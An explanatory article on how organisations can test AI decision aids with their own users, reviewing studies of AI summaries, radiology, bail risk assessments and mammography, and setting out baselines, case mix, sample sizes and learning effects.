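Designers who show both an AI summary and the material it summarises have to decide which comes first. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders on 278 Americans, using four products, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants read the description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative, so the two sometimes conflicted.

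Summaries moved ratings toward the summary by about 0.9 points on average when shown before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points when shown after. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on whatever comes first, but anchoring alone would also have weakened the effect of the reviews when they came second. A simpler explanation is that a summary adds little once people have read the reviews, while the reviews contain details that a summary leaves out.

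People also underestimated the summary's influence. It moved their rating more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. Asking users whether a summary affected their decision is therefore a poor way to find out.

The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show which order leads to better decisions. The better order depends on whether the summary is more reliable than people's own reading of the material. If it is less reliable, the material should come first. The order probably matters more on real websites, where people can stop reading after the summary, than in this experiment, where everyone had to go through both the summary and the material.

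## Testing an aid with its own users and cases

An organisation that wants to use one of these displays can seldom copy a published result, because its AI, users and cases will differ from those in the study. It can run its own test in six steps:

1. Measure how accurate people are without the AI, and how accurate the AI is without people.
2. Recruit the people who will use the aid, and have them make the decision they make at work.
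3. Give them cases in the proportions in which they normally arrive.
4. Randomly assign at least two forms of advice.
5. Score the cases the AI gets right separately from those it gets wrong.
6. Repeat the test after people have had practice.

Published studies often skip one or more of these steps, and sometimes that changes the conclusion.

### Measuring people and the AI separately

Besides their usual reference works, people in the unaided group need the information they would normally have about each case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history, which radiologists usually have and the AI lacked, made their diagnoses more accurate. The AI's probabilities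 made no difference to accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A test that showed the radiologists only the X-ray would have left out the main information they could add to the AI's.

The baselines are harder to measure when the decision affects which outcomes can be observed. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) overcame this problem using a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw a risk assessment in only some bail hearings.

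A judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is to require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and the other is to release someone who then misbehaves. If *N* defendants in a group would behave well when released without cash bail, then

mistakes = *N* − (released and behaved) + (released and misbehaved)

Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's mistakes from the other's. In an invented example, judges without the assessment release 600 people who behave and 150 who don't, while judges with it release 610 and 135. The first group makes *N* − 450 mistakes and the second *N* − 475, so the assessment prevents 25 mistakes whatever *N* is.

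In the actual trial, judges' decisions matched the assessment's recommendation in about 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and 75.5% when they could. Their error rate did not change. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges, largely because the assessment recommended cash bail too often.

By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A court therefore can't assume that another court's baselines apply to its own judges and defendants.

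### Using the real decision

Some researchers test explanations by asking people to predict the AI's answer, which is easier to arrange than having them make a real decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants saw photographs of meals with explanations from a simulated AI. Some explanations showed four similar meals for which the AI had fat content data, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

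People who had to predict the AI's answer trusted and preferred the display of similar meals, while those who had to judge the fat content themselves trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients. But this second group noticed the AI's errors more often with the similar meals. A designer who relied on the preferences of people making real decisions would therefore have chosen the display that was worse for catching errors.

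The ratings from the prediction task favoured the display that was better for catching errors, but probably by luck. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study an explanation that they might barely glance at when they have their own decision to make.

### Testing the people who will use the aid

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, the participants were laypeople or online workers, and about 45% of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Professionals may respond to the same display differently.

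In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. For example, praise for a specific effort counts as effective, but just saying "good job" doesn't. The AI was right on 80% of the cases.

| | Accuracy on cases the AI gets right | Accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
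| Tutors alone | 74.9% | 48.4% | 69.6% |
| Laypeople alone | 77.7% | 46.4% | 71.4% |
| Tutors with the AI's verdict | 79.4% | 34.0% | 70.3% |
| Laypeople with the AI's verdict | 86.6% | 24.5% | 74.2% |

When shown the verdict, laypeople overrelied more and tutors underrelied more. Following the AI worked better here because it was right 80% of the time, and neither group came close to that accuracy. If *R* and *W* stayed the same, the tutors would do better than the laypeople only with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time.

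This is weak evidence about expertise, because the tutors were no better at the task than the laypeople to begin with. They were 22 years old on average, and everyone took the same short training before starting. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise, but any such confidence was not justified on this task.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which display suits which clinician. They combined four studies that, by their count, included 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The clinicians answered first, then saw the AI's advice, sometimes with an explanation, and answered again. Among people reading heart traces, novices who saw advice without an explanation changed their answer in about a quarter of cases, always to the AI's answer, while experts did so in fewer than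 a tenth.

The paper recommends a display for each kind of user, such as explained advice for residents reading spinal X-rays and no AI for specialists reading the same images. These recommendations are less well supported than they appear from the totals. A single endoscopy study supplied 274 of the clinicians. In the X-ray study, seven orthopaedists judged 12 images each, so its three professional groups averaged between two and three people.

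Some of the paper's confidence intervals are also much too narrow. For a study of knee scans, it reports that specialists agreed with explained advice 70% of the time, with an interval from 69% to 71%. The study's 12 radiologists each judged 60 scans with explanations, so there were at most 720 of these decisions. With that number, chance alone would give a margin of at least 3 points either way.

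The radiologists in the knee study often kept a wrong answer when the AI's advice was right. Campagner and colleagues suggest making them more aware of what the technology can do. But the radiologists alone were right 79% of the time and the AI was right 80% of the time, so simply persuading them to follow it more would gain almost nothing.

Measured skill may be a better guide than job titles to who will benefit from an aid. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the decisions of the 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. Those who were less accurate alone gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. A difference of one standard deviation in either trait was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain, at least as large as the average gain of 0.5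 points (from 90.1% to 90.6%).

Martin measured each radiologist's skill on different cases from those used to measure the gain from AI. Otherwise, a radiologist who did badly by chance without the AI would look both unskilled and much improved by it. Campagner and colleagues didn't take this precaution when they divided clinicians into high and low performers, so their low performers may appear to benefit more than they did.

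### Keeping the natural mix of cases

Many researchers choose cases that the AI gets wrong unusually often, as in the hotel-review experiment. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of a hospital's scans, but the hospital tests four options on a set of scans where the AI is right on only 60%. The results below are invented.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Average in the test (60% right) | Average at work (90% right) |
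|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 58% | 66% | 71% |
| Evidence | 78% | 60% | 71% | 76% |
| Verdict | 84% | 45% | 68% | 80% |
| Verdict with explanation | 90% | 32% | 67% | 84% |

The three displays rank in the opposite order. A hospital that relied on the test average would choose the evidence display, and its staff would be right 8 percentage points less often than with the explained verdict.

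The last column weights the same scores by the real mix of cases. It is only an estimate, because *R* and *W* may change when people work with an AI that is wrong less often. Testing a smaller group on the natural mix would show how much they change.

The order of the errors can matter too. Chen and colleagues made sure that the AI was right on the first five cases with every display, so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it. This may have led them to follow its later errors more often than they would at work.

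Invented errors may also be too easy to catch. Seven of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI, which lets researchers decide where it goes wrong. Real errors tend to fall on cases that are also hard for people. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), an experiment with 69 physicians, found that they were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they saw no AI advice. The tutors and laypeople showed the same pattern, with a gap of more than 25 points. If researchers spread simulated errors at random, people will probably catch a larger share of them than they would of a real AI's errors. It is safer to use a random sample of the AI's own errors.

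### Comparing at least two forms of advice

A test that compares one display with no AI can show that the display helps, but not whether another display would help more. The obvious displays to compare are a bare verdict, which is quick and easy to read, and the most promising alternative.

The two displays should differ in only one respect if possible. The judges in Dane County saw three risk scores together with a recommendation based on them, so the trial can't show what effect the scores or the recommendation would have had alone.

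Testing many displays at once leaves fewer participants for each and makes chance results more likely. If nine displays were all as good as no AI, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one would look significantly different at the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95⁹, if the comparisons are independent). An organisation with few staff to spare will usually learn more from testing two displays than nine.

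### Splitting the results, and how many decisions that takes

The unaided group's results also need to be split by whether the AI was right or wrong on each case. Chen and colleagues report an overreliance rate of 66% for tutors who saw the AI's verdict, but tutors without the AI were already wrong on 52% of the cases the AI got wrong, so the verdict added about 14 points. For laypeople, it added 22 points to an unaided error rate of 54%.

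Splitting the results also leaves few decisions in the group that matters most for overreliance. If 50 people use each display on 20 cases, and the AI is right on 90% of them, each display gets 1,000 decisions, but only 100 are on the AI's errors. The margin of error for the difference between the two displays is then about 3 points for *R* and 14 points for *W*. The test would probably miss a 10-point difference in overreliance.

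To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in *W*, researchers would need roughly 1,600 decisions on the AI's errors for each display. Collecting that many from the natural mix of cases would take about 16,000 decisions per display. Detecting a 3-point difference in overall accuracy takes only about 2,800. These estimates assume accuracy near 50% on the AI's errors and 80% overall, and they rise if some people are consistently better than others. A practical compromise is to run the main test on the natural mix and add a batch of the AI's real errors to measure *W*.

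Having each person use every display also helps, because it removes differences between people from the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues chose this design because radiologists are expensive to recruit. Each radiologist worked with and without AI, and with and without the clinical history, in all four combinations and in random order. In one version, they saw the same patients each time, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

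Small tests often produce results that are "not statistically significant", which people easily misread as "no difference". When Martin looked at skill alone, its link with the gain from AI was not significant (*p* = 0.052). The estimate was that a radiologist one standard deviation more accurate would gain 0.34 points less, with an interval from about 0.68 points less to no difference, so the data were compatible with a fairly strong link. When the analysis also accounted for how well radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy, the estimate doubled and became clearly significant.

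To show that one option is about as good as another, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they could accept, then check whether the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish breast screening trial, MASAI, that used this method. Its main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors find before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers set the limit at a 20% increase in these cancers.

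The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.41), so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. But the whole confidence interval lies below the agreed limit of 1.20, which is enough to conclude that AI was not worse by more than that limit. The trial needed 105,934 women because interval cancers are rare, and only about 175 of the women had one.

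### Repeating the test after practice

A test with newcomers can overstate or understate how much an aid helps experienced users. Experienced fact-checkers no longer clearly benefited from seeing evidence, while people who have learned when an AI goes wrong may benefit more from its advice.

Researchers rarely look at this learning directly. Of the ten studies with outcome feedback that Berger and colleagues found, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed from one case to the next. The others reported an average over all cases, which could hide a large improvement. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with data on every decision and found that people learned to side with a more accurate AI over time when they had informative signals, but not otherwise.

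So extra cases alone may not be enough. A test could let people practise with the correct answer shown after each case, then score them on new cases. If they will never get feedback at work, a second group should practise without it. Comparing the two groups would show whether training with feedback is worth paying for.

People's habits in using an aid can keep changing for much longer than most experiments last. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off.

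The radiologists may have learned how reliable the AI was, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The rejection rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose 88 of every 100 alerts are real clots and 12 are false alarms. Radiologists who reject 12 alerts might be rejecting exactly the false alarms, or they might be rejecting 10 real clots and 2 false alarms. To find out, the hospital would need to check each year who was right.

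Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, a difference that a department-wide average would hide. Radiologists' experience had no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the AI.

### What studies of real work have tested

Field studies avoid many of these problems, because professionals make real decisions about the cases that actually arrive. But most compare an aid with no aid, so they can't show which display is best.

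| Setting | What professionals saw | What changed | Compared forms of advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden | Risk scores and marks on suspicious areas | Detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without AI | No |
| Lung scans, United States | Alert, key image and heat map | Rejection of positive findings fell from 30% to 12% | No |
| Bail, Dane County | Risk scores with a recommendation | Agreement rose by 5.6 points, errors stayed the same | No |
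| Bail, Kentucky | Risk level, later with a recommendation | Release without money bail rose by 30–40% in borderline cases | Yes |

The breast-screening result is the most encouraging. Screening detected a larger share of the cancers in the AI group, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in the work of reading scans. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography that has reported results so far.

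However, Lund University explains that the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan, and that the AI also marked suspicious findings for them. The trial shows that the whole arrangement works, but the improvement could have come from the marks, the scores or the way they directed radiologists' attention. Hiding the marks from a random half of the AI group would have separated these effects.

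The study of lung scans has a similar limitation, because the AI also moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the radiologists' queue. The monthly number of these scans per radiologist almost doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, and patients' death rates stayed roughly the same. These results are reassuring about the system as a whole, but the hospital introduced it site by site without randomising patients, and the study didn't vary what radiologists saw.

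In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The results of the Dane County trial are consistent with that conclusion.

The effect was larger in Kentucky, the only one of the four settings where the form of advice changed while the predictions stayed the same. Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had none of the risk factors on the court's checklist. Judges could see without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk, so the recommendation gave them almost no new information, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points after it arrived. This supports the view that the recommendation worked by changing judges' incentives.

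Even so, a rise in releases doesn't show that the decisions became more accurate. None of the four studies randomly assigned professionals to different forms of advice and then compared how often they were right. A hospital or court that already uses an AI could run such a comparison fairly cheaply by randomly varying how the advice is displayed from case to case and checking the outcomes later.
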